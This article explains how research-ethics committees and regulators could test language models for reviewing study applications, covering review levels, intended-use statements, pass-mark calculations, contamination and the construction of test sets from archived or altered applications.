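# Testing language models for research-ethics and regulatory review before they are put to use

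## What ethics committees and regulators check, and what a model might do for them

Research on people cannot start until an ethics committee approves it. This committee is called a research ethics committee (REC) in Britain and an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. Its members read the research team's application, weigh the risks to participants against the expected benefits, and ask for changes where they see problems. Several groups have proposed that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do part of this work. Before using a model, a committee needs to test whether it is accurate and consistent enough, first on applications whose problems are already known and then with the people who would use it.

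Some committees have probably started using models before such tests. In *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), a World Health Organization expert group judged it likely that some committees or individual members already use commercial models not designed for ethics review.

### One application, from submission to decision

An imaginary ethics committee receives 600 applications a year. One in five, or 120, has a serious defect, meaning a problem that the committee would require the researchers to fix before approval. One of these 120 applications comes from a hospital team that wants to test text-message reminders for people who take HIV tablets. The team would send 200 adults a daily message for six months and take finger-stick blood samples to see whether the reminders work. The application contains a protocol (the document that sets out what the study will do, to whom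 and why), a consent form, an information sheet for participants, and attachments such as the recruitment poster.

A member of the committee's staff first checks that the file is complete. The poster is missing, so the file goes back to the team and returns a few days later. This work is dull, but it affects how long review takes. In *Chat-IRB?*, an essay in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) draw on their own experience to blame part of the delay in ethics review on submissions with missing documents, contradictions and heavy jargon.

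The next step is to determine the level of review, which under American rules depends on "minimal risk". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines this as harm or discomfort no more likely and no greater than people encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. The table follows the practice of one university, California State University, Bakersfield, as described in its *3 Levels of IRB Review*.

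| Level | Who reviews | Which studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | A staff coordinator | Minimal risk, and in an exempt category | Anonymous surveys; data without identifying details |
| Expedited | Two experienced members | Minimal risk, and only procedures on a federal list | Finger-stick blood samples; deception in a behavioural study |
| Full board | The committee in a meeting | More than minimal risk | Illegal behaviour; research with children |

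Expedited review involves fewer people, but the ethical standard is the same. Under the US Office for Human Research Protections' *Expedited Review Procedures Guidance* (2003), the reviewers may approve a study, require changes or refer it to the full board, but they may not reject it.

Finger-stick sampling is on the federal list, so the staff member proposes expedited review for the HIV study. The reviewer notices that the daily message will appear on a locked phone, where a partner or an employer could read it. The reviewer thinks this is more than minimal risk, so the study goes to the full board. According to Kennesaw State University's *Types of IRB Review*, a study needs the full committee whenever the reviewer finds more than minimal risk, even if its procedures are on the list. Similarly, under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), a sub-committee can deal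 with proposals that raise no material ethical issues, while a full meeting needs at least five members, including the chair and a lay member.

At the meeting, a second problem comes up. The protocol schedules four blood samples, but the information sheet lists two. The committee sends both queries to the team, which rewrites the messages and corrects the sheet. The chair then checks the revision and confirms approval. A British committee has 30 days from a valid application to give its first outcome, and 10 days from receiving any further information to give its final one. It can give a favourable opinion, with or without conditions, or an unfavourable one.

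Finding the two defects requires very different abilities from a model. Anyone who compares the protocol with the information sheet line by line will find the missing blood samples. The documents don't mention the lit-up phone, so a reviewer will find that problem only by thinking about how participants live.

### What falls to the regulators

Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document*, British ethics committees do not re-examine the quality of the science, which is the responsibility of the sponsor (the organisation that answers for the study), and they take the applicant's information on trust. They also do not give legal opinions, though they must not approve research that they believe would break the law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has the primary legal responsibility for considering safety in drug trials. Its assessors examine matters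 that most committee members could not judge, such as the laboratory evidence behind the first dose and how the manufacturer makes the drug. A model that fills its report with criticisms of the statistics may therefore be of little help to a British ethics committee, even if every criticism is correct.

Animal research has a separate system, because an animal cannot consent and the experiment may be meant to harm it. In Britain the Home Office licenses each project. Trained inspectors assess every application, and the department grants a licence only where the expected benefits justify the likely harms to the animals, according to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Jones, 2026, *Animal Experiments*). Inspectors also check whether the work could be done without animals (another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments*). Each laboratory also has its own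 Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body, which advises on the "three Rs": replacing animals where possible, reducing their number and refining procedures so that they suffer less.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a short word or a piece of one. It produces an answer one token at a time. Recent models generate a long stretch of working, often called a chain of thought, before the answer.

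The prompt is the text that the user supplies. For ethics review, it might include instructions, the committee's checklist and the whole application. In retrieval, software searches a store of policies and past decisions for the passages closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model works from them as well as from its training. Fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training on specialised material, such as a committee's old decision letters. When a policy changes, staff using retrieval replace one document in the store, whereas a fine-tuned model may need training again.

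The same input can give different outputs because of sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Suppose that after "The consent form is" the model gives "adequate" a probability of 55% and "incomplete" 45%. Two runs on the same form will then disagree about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495). A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 0.5 the split becomes roughly 60 to 40, and as *T* approaches zero the probability of drawing the more likely word approaches 100%. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend a low setting, which makes a model more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If "adequate" is the right word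 here, lowering *T* from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of correct answers from 55% to about 60%, but if "incomplete" is right, the share falls from 45% to about 40%.

### The Chat-IRB proposal

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that committees should use a model adapted to ethics review and then to one institution, rather than rely on a general chatbot. They propose adapting it through fine-tuning, retrieval and careful prompts, with material including past applications, decision letters, minutes, local policies and the relevant law. People would still make the final decisions.

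They describe four uses. In pre-review screening, the model checks a new submission for gaps and possible breaches of the rules, and recommends exempt, expedited or full-board review. This check should catch the HIV study's missing poster, and researchers could run it on their own drafts. In preliminary review, the model writes a report that members use as a starting point. The report summarises the study, lists relevant guidelines and earlier cases, and tentatively assesses risks and benefits. In consistency checking, once the committee has a decision in mind, the model compares it with past decisions and policies and points out departures. It could also compare the protocol with the consent information, and so catch the two missing blood samples. In decision support, members put questions to the model while they deliberate.

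These uses differ in how close they come to the committee's judgement. In SPIRIT's interview *Chat-IRB?*, the co-author Joel Seah counts screening and summaries among the simple applications. Prompting a committee to reconsider a decision is more substantive, because the output can then influence whether a study goes ahead. It is also much easier to score whether a model notices a missing poster than to score its tentative view on risk, so good results in screening are little evidence of how well it would perform in the other uses.

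Porsdam Mann and colleagues want "rigorous testing and validation" before any live use. Quantitative tests would use benchmark tasks, meaning fixed cases with reference answers. Committee staff, members and others such as legal counsel would judge whether the output is useful and fair. Evaluators would also compare the model's reasoning with the committee's decisions in similar cases. After launch, regular audits would examine where and why reviewers departed from the model's advice.

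This is a sensible list of what to examine, but it is far from a test that a committee could run, since the essay gives no number of cases and no pass mark. Using past decisions as the yardstick is also awkward, because the argument for the tool starts from the complaint that committees decide similar cases differently. Seah says in the interview that old decisions should guide a committee without binding it, and that a committee should be free to disregard the ones it now considers mistaken. That is a reasonable rule for members, but a test needs a firmer one, because somebody has to settle which old decisions were mistaken before marking the model against them.

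The essay reports no experiment either. Porsdam Mann and colleagues predict that local material will make a model more accurate and more sensitive to context, and they call for pilot studies of feasibility and impact. WHO also leans towards purpose-built models, but with more reservations. Its experts doubt that one model could support committee members with very different expertise, and they insist that it should not replace deliberation among people. They also warn that once researchers know a model screens their applications, they can learn to avoid the phrases that trigger a flag, a problem that tests on old applications will not reveal.

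### The Animals in Science Committee's letter

Britain's advisers on animal research have considered much the same uses and recommended none of them so far. *Generative AI in animals in science* (Robinson, 2026) is a February 2026 letter from the chair of the Animals in Science Committee to the Home Office minister Lord Hanson. Robinson thinks some applicants are very probably already using language models, for instance to write the plain-language summaries in their applications. Inspectors and review bodies might use them to screen applications against a list of criteria, find similar studies and licences, remind reviewers of relevant past cases, take minutes, and do an initial harm-benefit analysis. Robinson says the committee endorses none of these uses and that all need further investigation.

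The letter raises three concerns. The first is hallucination, the tendency of models to produce plausible but unfounded statements. Robinson warns that a single invented reference could have disastrous consequences if someone used it to justify a licence, and cites a public leaderboard on which the most reliable models hallucinate in about 1 response in 200 and the least reliable in almost a third. This range is a good reason for a committee to test the specific model it plans to use, though leaderboard rates can't be assumed to hold for licence applications. The second concern is data security, since the documents are often highly sensitive. The third is public trust. Nobody knows whether people would accept oversight that involves AI, and Robinson wants regular surveys of public attitudes to resume.

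Hanson (2026) replied in July that officials would commission advice on AI from the committee to inform future guidance. In the meantime, the regulator would remind laboratories that they remain responsible for the accuracy of anything they submit, whatever tools they use. Neither letter cites a test of a model on real licence applications. Some medicines regulators, by contrast, already use AI tools.

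### Four separate questions

Discussions of these tools tend to conflate several things that need different evidence. The example of the invented committee, which has 120 seriously defective applications among 600, helps to distinguish them.

To check a model's accuracy, the committee runs it on past applications and counts the defective ones it flags, the defective ones it misses and the sound ones it flags. The committee has to count both kinds of error. If 120 of 600 applications are defective, for example, a model that flags all 600 catches every defective one but is useless, because it also flags the 480 sound ones.

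A model may give different answers when it reviews the same applications again. Suppose it catches 100 of 120 defective applications on Monday and 100 again on Tuesday. The score is the same, but the 20 it misses on Tuesday may all be different from the 20 it missed on Monday. In that case, whether the model catches the defect depends on the day for 40 applications, a third of the defective ones. Only repeated runs on the same cases can show this.

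A committee may be unable to use a model because it fails on scanned attachments or because the institution forbids staff to upload confidential protocols. The committee may also lack the time to check the model's reports. At 20 minutes each, 600 reports a year would take 200 hours to check, and in Britain the committee's members are unpaid volunteers.

A model that scores well on its own may not improve a committee's review, because the reviewers already find most defects without help. Suppose they catch 100 of 120 defects and the model also catches 100. If these are the same 100, the committee gains nothing except perhaps speed. If the model catches 15 of the 20 that the reviewers miss, and they act on every one, the total rises to 115. But the model then misses 15 that the reviewers find on their own, and if they stop looking for anything the model has not raised, the total falls back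 to 100. The committee can learn whether reviewers would do this only by comparing their work with and without the model.

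## Defining the model's role and the errors that matter

Before testing a model, a committee has to write an intended-use statement that sets out the task, the types of document and the languages the model will handle, who will use the output, and what that person does when the model flags a problem and when it flags nothing. The committee cannot test whether a model "helps with ethics review", because no result would count as a failure.

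For the hospital team's HIV study, "The model assists reviewers with consent documents" could describe a program that checks reading age or one that rewrites the form. A testable version would be "The model compares the procedures in the protocol with those in the English information sheet and lists every difference, with page numbers, for the lead reviewer." Under this statement, the model should report the two missing blood samples, but overlooking the message on the locked phone would not count as an error. The committee also knows which documents to collect for the test, and that a good result will not show how well the model handles consent forms in Spanish.

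The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants drug companies to start in the same way. Under its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a company first states the question its model will help answer. It then defines the "context of use", which covers what the model does, how people will use the output, and whether other evidence will feed into the same decision. For an ethics committee, the main other evidence is the reviewers' own reading.

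### When the model flags nothing

When a model flags a problem, a reviewer can check the passage, so a false alarm only takes some time to dismiss. A missed problem leaves the reviewer with no passage to check, and it goes unnoticed unless somebody reads the application as carefully as they would without the model.

The model also makes careful reading less rewarding, and an unpaid volunteer may well start to skim the applications it leaves unflagged. In the earlier case, the reviewers and the model each catch 100 defective applications, and the reviewers miss 15 of those the model catches. If the model also wrongly flags 120 of the 480 sound applications, it leaves 380 unflagged. Of these, 20 are defective, and the reviewers would find 15 by reading all 380. They would therefore find a defect in one in 25 of the unflagged applications, compared with one in six of all applications before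 the model was introduced.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that members may engage less deeply with an application if they believe an AI system has already done the difficult work, and that their ethical skills could weaken over time. They suggest training, and reminders in the system's output that it is no substitute for human judgement. They have no measurements of the problem or the remedies, so a committee should not assume that a reminder will keep members engaged.

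The FDA's third step is to assess "model risk", which combines the model's influence, meaning how much its output counts beside other evidence, with the consequence of a wrong decision. The draft gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a company is testing a drug with a life-threatening side effect, and a model alone decides which participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. The dangerous output is a rating of "low risk" for a participant, which is equivalent to raising no flag. In the other, a model checks from images whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume also has serious consequences, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall model risk is medium.

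An ethics committee can raise its model's influence from low to high without changing the software, by letting people stop reading unflagged applications. Checking a sample of these would protect the committee less well than sampling protects the vial manufacturer. A faulty filling machine is likely to affect many vials in a batch, so a sample will probably reveal the fault, whereas a defect in one application is usually unrelated to the next. If reviewers fully read a tenth of the 380 unflagged applications, they would find about two of the 20 defective ones. They would learn that the model misses defects, but the other 18 defective applications would still go through.

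### Four tasks and the evidence they need

The easiest task to test is finding a missing consent element. American regulations list what a consent form must contain, such as a statement that taking part is voluntary, and two careful people will nearly always agree on whether each element is there. The committee needs forms with and without the element so it can count both misses and false alarms. Some forms will include the element but leave it useless, such as a contact line with no phone number. The intended-use statement should specify beforehand whether these count as missing.

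When two documents in an application contradict each other, the tester can still prove the right answer by pointing to two passages, but the model has to find them. An application with five documents has ten pairs to compare. Giving the model only the two relevant paragraphs would remove most of the difficulty, so the test should use complete applications and give credit only when the model cites both passages. It should also include harmless differences, such as "up to four samples" in the protocol and "four samples" in the information sheet, because a model that reports every difference in wording will make the real contradictions hard to find.

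Old files record the level of review each study was given, but that level may have been wrong. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe some studies going to the full board while very similar ones were classed as exempt or expedited. In the HIV study, the staff member and the reviewer disagreed. Several people therefore need to classify each test case independently, and the results have to show whether the model's errors were too high or too low. If a model classifies 90 of 100 studies correctly and places the other ten too high, some meeting time is wasted. If it places them too low, an expedited reviewer can still refer a study to the full board, but a study wrongly classed as exempt may never be seen by anyone except a staff coordinator.

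Weighing risk against benefit has no agreed right answer against which to score a model. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that biomedical risks, such as a drug's known side effects, are often measurable, while risks to reputation or privacy are more subjective, and they expect committees to judge these differently. A model that agrees with one committee may only be reproducing that committee's habits. Experts could compare the model's analysis with one by members, without knowing which is which, and judge whether each covers the serious risks and has sound reasoning. This would test the quality of the analysis but not whether its conclusion is right. Testing whether members make better decisions with the analysis would take another experiment. For now, a committee would do better to ask the model for a list of risks, check that list against the risks members found, and do the weighing itself.

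### Setting the pass marks

A pass mark is the lowest score at which the committee would use the model. According to the FDA's draft, the criteria should be stricter for riskier models, but the draft gives no method for setting the pass mark. One method is to express both kinds of error in reviewers' time.

The committee needs two figures for this. The first is the time it takes to check a flagged application, which the committee can measure on a few examples. Suppose this is 20 minutes, whether or not the flag is right. The second is the number of hours the committee would work to find one more serious defect, which is a value judgement. Suppose the members settle on eight hours, because a missed defect can harm participants.

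The reviewers already catch 100 defective applications, so a model that catches 110 must catch at least ten that they miss. At eight hours each, these ten justify 80 hours of checking, which is enough for 240 flagged applications. Up to 120 of those may be the defective ones, which leaves room for 120 false alarms. As a formula,

*F* = (*E* × *V* / *t*) − *D*

where *F* is the number of sound applications that the model may flag, *E* the extra defective applications it catches, *V* the hours that each is worth, *t* the hours needed to check a flag, and *D* the number of defective applications. Here *F* = (10 × 8 / ⅓) − 120 = 120. The accuracy marks are therefore a sensitivity (the share of defective applications caught) of at least 110 in 120, or about 92%, and a specificity (the share of sound applications left unflagged) of at least 360 in 480, or 75%.

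These marks depend heavily on the eight-hour figure. Choosing four hours would allow no false alarms, and choosing twelve would allow 240. Lay members should help to choose the figure, since a miss can harm participants and a false alarm takes up reviewers' time. The calculation can also rule out a design before anyone tests it. Checking a report on every application would take 200 hours, and to justify that time the model would have to find 25 extra defective applications, but the reviewers miss only 20.

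Consistency needs its own threshold, since two runs with the same score can miss different applications. The invented committee allows the result to change between runs for no more than 5% of applications. It based this limit on a judgement about fairness to applicants, not on the cost calculation.

The committee's full statement follows. The numbers refer to a year's applications, and the number of cases needed to test them is a separate calculation.

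| Item | What the committee writes |
|---|---|
| Task | List problems that the committee would require the researchers to fix: missing consent elements, contradictions between documents, and risks to participants that the protocol does not address. Cite the relevant passages. |
| Outside the task | Proposing a review level; weighing risk against benefit; judging the statistics; recommending approval or rejection. |
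| Documents | Protocol, consent form, information sheet and recruitment material, as typed files. Staff check scanned attachments by hand. |
| Language | English. A bilingual reviewer checks translated forms. |
| User | The lead reviewer, who writes down their own comments before opening the model's list. |
| After a flag | The reviewer reads the cited passages, then accepts or rejects each finding and records why. Only accepted findings go to the researchers. |
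| After no flag | The review continues exactly as it would without the model. Nobody shortens it or lowers its level. The screen shows "no findings", never "no problems". |
| Accuracy | In each run, the model names the serious defect in at least 110 of the 120 defective applications and flags at most 120 of the 480 sound ones. |
| Consistency | Between two runs, at most 6 of the 120 defective applications change between caught and missed, and at most 24 of the 480 sound ones change between flagged and unflagged. |
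| Workload | Checking takes at most 20 minutes per flagged application on average, and at most 80 hours a year. |

A flag that names the wrong problem does not count as a catch. The committee reports results separately for each of the three kinds of problem, because a model could reach 110 by catching missing elements and contradictions while overlooking many of the unaddressed risks.

The committee asks reviewers to write their own comments first, which gives up most of the time the model might have saved. A model that passes would catch more defects than the reviewers do, so somebody will probably suggest that reviewers stop reading the applications it doesn't flag. Up to ten defective applications a year could then pass review because nobody read them. That might still be better than the 20 that reviewers miss today, but skipping these readings would be a different intended use that gives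 the model far more influence. It would need a new statement, stricter marks and another test.

### Why the marks have to stay where they are

Suppose the model catches 104 of the 120 defective applications, and the committee then lowers the passing mark from 110 to 104. This makes it much easier for a weak model to pass by luck. A model that catches 85% of defects in the long run would average 102 in a test of this size. It would reach 110 only about 2% of the time, but 104 about 36% of the time. If the committee would have lowered the mark to fit any score, the model could not have failed.

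Sometimes there is a good reason to change a mark. Reviewers might find that checking a flag takes ten minutes instead of 20. The committee can then recalculate the mark, but it should test the new one on applications it has not yet used and report both results. The FDA's draft similarly has companies write a plan, carry it out and report any departures from it. If the evidence is too weak, a company can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, introduce controls, test more rigorously, improve the model, or revise or abandon the use. The draft does not list simply lowering the mark as an option, although a model with less influence could justify a less strict one.

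### What official bodies ask for

A committee can use the FDA's draft as a template but is not bound by it. The draft recommends that companies using AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs test the model on data kept separate from the data used to develop it, and report the uncertainty in every performance figure. Where a person works with the model, they should evaluate the two together. The FDA's list of *newly added guidance documents* from 12 January to 20 October 2026 contains no final version, so the guidance was still a draft that autumn. A final version may use different vocabulary because, according to the FDA's website (2026), an executive order now has federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

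The draft does not cover the tools that the FDA's own staff use, such as Elsa, a language model that helps them write and summarise reports. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the agency's chief AI officer and the commissioner who championed Elsa have both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, said it was unclear who now leads and governs AI across the agency.

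A 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, covers federal agencies' own use of AI. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, with tests that reflect the results they expect in practice. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model can send it questions and study the answers. Most ethics committees would have to test a commercial model the same way. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with existing procedures, and someone who did not develop the system must check the assessment. After launch, the agency must monitor performance, train users and offer human review to people affected by a decision. The memorandum sets no pass marks. It exempts small, time-limited pilots if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and staff follow the required practices where they can.

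Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on, for example, people's rights, health or safety. Human oversight alone does not remove a system from this category. The memorandum does not apply to a university's ethics committee, but a committee inside a federal agency would have to decide whether its model is a principal basis for approving studies. It probably is not if reviewers still read every application. If they skip the applications that the model does not flag, those approvals seem to rest on its output alone.

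The definition leaves agencies considerable room for interpretation. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office said in August 2026 that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required practices or stop using the systems. When FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done, some had complied, while others had reclassified their systems or still had work to finish. A few appeared to have missed the deadline. An ethics committee could avoid testing in the same way, by describing its model as only an aid, which is a good reason to document what happens when the model flags nothing.

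The FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. The law firm McGuireWoods describes them as high-level and notes that they are not formal guidance. Like the FDA's draft, they deal with AI that generates or analyses evidence about drugs.

Research ethics has even less guidance. Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (March 2026) summarises an article by Mohammad Hosseini and colleagues, who say that ethics, biosafety and animal-research committees lack clear guidance specific to AI. They call for guidelines on using AI to prepare or review applications to these committees. Two of the co-authors work for Advarra, which provides ethics review and so has a commercial interest in the content of any guidelines.

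Britain's Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees the ethics committees for health research, began by testing AI on past applications, with the applicants' approval. In a September 2024 blog post, *AI and the HRA*, chief executive Matt Westmore described this "pre-pilot", in which staff were trying out AI for specific parts of the review process. He promised to share the results in the following months and hoped to run a larger pilot in 2025.

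## Building a test set from past applications

The committee has its pass marks and now needs applications to test the model on. Its own archive is the best source because it holds the kind of documents the model would process in use, together with the reviewers' objections. But staff keep the files to administer studies, and even a well-kept file can make a test invalid. For example, the HIV study's file ends with an information sheet that correctly lists all four blood samples, so that version can't show whether the model would notice a missing one.

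### Permission and sampling

Applicants submitted their protocols for review, not for software tests, so the first step is to ask their permission, as the Health Research Authority did. Two research groups that studied whole archives got access through the bodies that hold them. Gryaznov, Odutayo and colleagues (2020) obtained 852 approved trial protocols from ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany, Canada and Britain for *Rationale and design of repeated cross-sectional studies to evaluate the reporting quality*. Each committee gave them a mandate, everyone who extracted data signed a confidentiality agreement, and the final database identifies trials only by code. For *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence*, Vogt, Reichlin and colleagues (2016) worked under a contract with the Swiss veterinary office that guaranteed applicants confidentiality.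 In both projects the files were read by people, so a committee that plans to send files to a company's model should ask for permission for that specifically.

Staff then list every application from the chosen period, including withdrawn and rejected ones, with its date, study type, participants, level of review and outcome. If they pick cases from memory instead, they will pick the memorable ones. The invented committee lists last year's 600 applications. Its reviewers recorded a serious defect in 100 of them. The other 500 look sound, but 20 of those have a serious defect that the reviewers missed.

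Applicants refuse permission for 24 applications. The committee drops another 16 because they are repeat applications for studies already on the list, and near-copies could end up in both the prompt-development material and the test. It also drops 20 that fall outside the intended use because they are scans or their main documents are in another language. This leaves 540 applications, of which 92 have a serious defect on record.

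Suppose preparing a file takes an hour. Defective applications are scarce, so the committee takes all 92. It draws a random half of the other 448, which saves 224 hours and gives a sample of 316. This sample has a larger share of defective applications than a normal year, and the committee has to allow for that when scoring. A committee with a larger archive can draw separately from each group it cares about. Gryaznov and colleagues, for instance, took 45 protocols a year from Freiburg and 45 from Hamilton, drawing some from each third of the year's submissions.

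### Recovering the version first submitted

By the time a committee approves an application, the researchers have fixed its defects. If the committee tests the model on the HIV study's final documents, the model will correctly report no contradiction about blood samples, and the committee will wrongly record a miss. To detect this error, somebody has to search the test documents for the passage containing each recorded defect. If the passage isn't there, the file contains the wrong version. Earlier versions may survive in the submission system, in email attachments or in the copies that went to reviewers.

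Which version of an application counts as "first submitted" depends on the model's intended use. A model that checks completeness needs to be tested on the HIV study's file as it first arrived, missing the recruitment poster, whereas a model for the lead reviewer needs to be tested on the complete file.

The invented committee cannot recover the first version of 12 of the 92 defective applications (13%) or of 14 of the 224 others (6%). The loss is uneven because researchers who had to correct a document often saved the new version over the old one. Vogt and colleagues had a similar problem, with 94 of 1,590 eligible applications incomplete or missing from the archive. When files are lost, the cases that remain are the well-documented and probably easier ones. Staff can check for this by comparing the lost files with the rest by study type, review level and kind of defect, and can then look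 for replacements of the same type from an earlier year. In this example, the committee accepts and reports the loss, which leaves 290 usable applications.

Approval doesn't prove that an application was sound. Vogt and colleagues searched 1,277 approved Swiss animal-research applications for seven safeguards against bias, such as random allocation and a sample-size calculation. They found none in 711 applications, although the form explicitly asked for three of the seven. The Swiss authorities may not have thought it was their job to require these safeguards. Even so, a tester who labels every approved application "no defect" will penalise a model for flagging real gaps.

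### Removing traces of the review

Staff must remove the committee's decision letter from the test file, but smaller traces can also reveal the answer. A consent form may contain tracked changes, a margin comment or a sentence that begins "As the committee requested", and its filename may end in "v3_corrected". Staff should export clean text from the first version instead of deleting marks from a later one. As a check, they can give a model only the filenames, headers and document properties and ask it which applications had defects. If the model does better than chance, the files still contain traces that need to be removed.

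A system that draws on the committee's past decisions, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose, can leak the answer in another way. If its store includes the HIV study's letter, the model can look up the problem with the locked phone. The committee therefore has to remove every document about the test applications, including minutes and later amendments, from the store and any fine-tuning data. One sign of a leak is a finding that repeats a reviewer's wording without citing any passage in the application.

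Staff then de-identify the applications by replacing the names of people, hospitals and sponsors and removing registration numbers and CVs. They have to make each replacement in every document, since changing "Dr Lee" to "Dr Shah" in the protocol but not in the consent form creates a contradiction that was not in the original. They should keep details that affect the ethics, such as a clinic being the only one within 100 miles, which may make patients feel unable to refuse its study. A trial in a very rare disease may remain recognisable whatever staff remove, and the committee may have to leave it out of the test set.

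### Splitting by date

The committee's files are private, but information about many of the studies is public. Trial registries publish the design, and journals later publish the results. A model may therefore have been trained on a test's source material even if the test itself never leaked, which *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls derivative contamination. Keeping the test secret does not prevent this. If a published report of the HIV trial mentions that a partner read one of the messages, a model may raise the problem because it has seen the report, and the committee would wrongly conclude that the model can foresee such risks in a new study.

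The committee can limit this by splitting the applications by date. The 70 from January to March form a development set, which staff may use to adjust the prompt as often as they like. The 220 from April to December form the sealed set, which nobody uses until the prompt and settings are final. Suppose the model's training data ends in June. Of the 60 defective applications in the sealed set, 20 arrived before July and 40 afterwards. If the model catches 19 of the 20 earlier ones (95%) but only 28 of the 40 later ones (70%), it may have seen material about the earlier studies.

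*InteractBench* (2026) applies a similar check to programming problems by moving the cut year and looking for a sudden change in the score. Six models showed only gradual changes. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), a statistical signal of memorisation was 5 to 15 percentage points lower for test years after a model's training cutoff than for earlier years. The invented committee could not detect a drop that small in its own scores, because a ten-point gap between groups of 20 and 40 could easily be chance.

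*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cautions that recent publication alone does not make a test set clean. A protocol submitted in September, for example, may contain pages copied from a trial registered two years earlier. According to *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), special detection methods largely fail to pick up knowledge of later events. The committee can ask the model to describe each study from its title alone, and compare its scores on registered and unregistered studies. It should switch off web search during the test so that the model cannot look the trial up. If a commercial model's training data is secret, the committee will often have to enter "unknown" under "contamination" in the test's documentation.

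Recent cases are also more useful because they follow current rules. The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement*, a guideline on what trial protocols should contain, added a section on open science and another on how patients and the public take part in designing and running the trial. A reviewer in 2023 is unlikely to have asked for either. If a model's apparent false alarms cluster in the older files and refer to newer requirements, the reference answers are out of date. The committee can give the model the rules that applied on the day of submission, or have people re-mark the old applications under today's rules. A change of rules in July would also interfere with the contamination check, because a difference between the scores before and after could then come from either the new rules or contamination.

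### Published, fictional and altered cases

Published cases are easy to obtain. *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing* tests Gemini and DeepSeek on cases from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which are public and free of copyright restrictions, so the project needed no ethics approval. However, a model may have seen both the case and its answer in training. Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, use engineering-ethics cases in which the facts appear together with the board's analysis and conclusions. A tester would have to extract the facts and check that their wording doesn't hint at the verdict. Published cases also tend to be short and focus on one instructive dilemma, while a reviewer may have to notice a single wrong number deep in a long application. Published cases are therefore useful for developing a prompt but poor evidence of how a model will do on full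 applications.

A newly written fictional case cannot be in the training data. The committee can share it freely and use it to cover a situation that the archive lacks. But its author decides which details to mention, and an author who has a defect in mind tends to leave a clue to it. Published results on fictional cases may partly reflect these choices.

Inserting a defect into a real, sound application keeps the length and disorder of real documents and lets the tester know exactly what is wrong. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, used this method because they could obtain only six confidential grant proposals. They made 42 kinds of change, such as inflating a budget, removing key staff or deleting the explanation of an acronym, and had one small open model review each altered version. A review counted as correct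 only if it criticised the change or an obvious consequence of it. The overall detection rate was 21.2%, which is weak evidence about how stronger models would perform. The thousands of reviews also covered only six proposals, all in computer science, which limits how far the results generalise.

The model scored highest on changes to how well a proposal fitted the funding call, with an average of 0.41 out of 1, and lowest on damage to clarity, with 0.06. Thorne and colleagues made the changes to fit by editing the call documents. They suspect that these edits stood out because many such documents are public and the model had learned what they normally contain. If so, public text affected the scores even though the test was built from unpublished proposals.

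The choice of defects can raise or lower a model's score. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model had to find 450 errors planted in 150 academic papers. In the runs it completed, it found 75% of the absurd insertions but only 50% of the sentences whose meaning the researchers had reversed. In *FLAWS* (2025), a set of 713 papers with errors written by language models, errors from GPT-5 were generally harder to find than errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro. *FLAWS* does not guarantee that every inserted error is really an error. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every review system did worse on real mistakes than on inserted contradictions, so inserted defects are likely to make a model look better than it is.

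Inserted defects also don't show how common each type of defect is. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) planted discrepancies in the reports of a simulated cancer trial, choosing the types for targeted testing rather than to match their natural frequency. A committee should report results on inserted and real defects separately, and give more weight to the real ones when deciding whether the model has passed.

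### Matched pairs

Testing a model on both a sound application and a copy with an inserted defect shows whether the model responds to the defect itself or simply flags many problems in any application.

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs on a large scale. It tests whether AI assistants help professionals break their own codes of ethics, not whether they can review research. A language model generated 3,433 requests that each conflict with a specific clause in one of 15 Russian-language codes, for notaries, nurses, accountants and others. Each request is paired with a harmless one that has the same setting, people and constraints and differs only in being legitimate. Anichkov and colleagues ran 14 combinations of model and reasoning mode on 279 of the pairs, and another model judged the answers.

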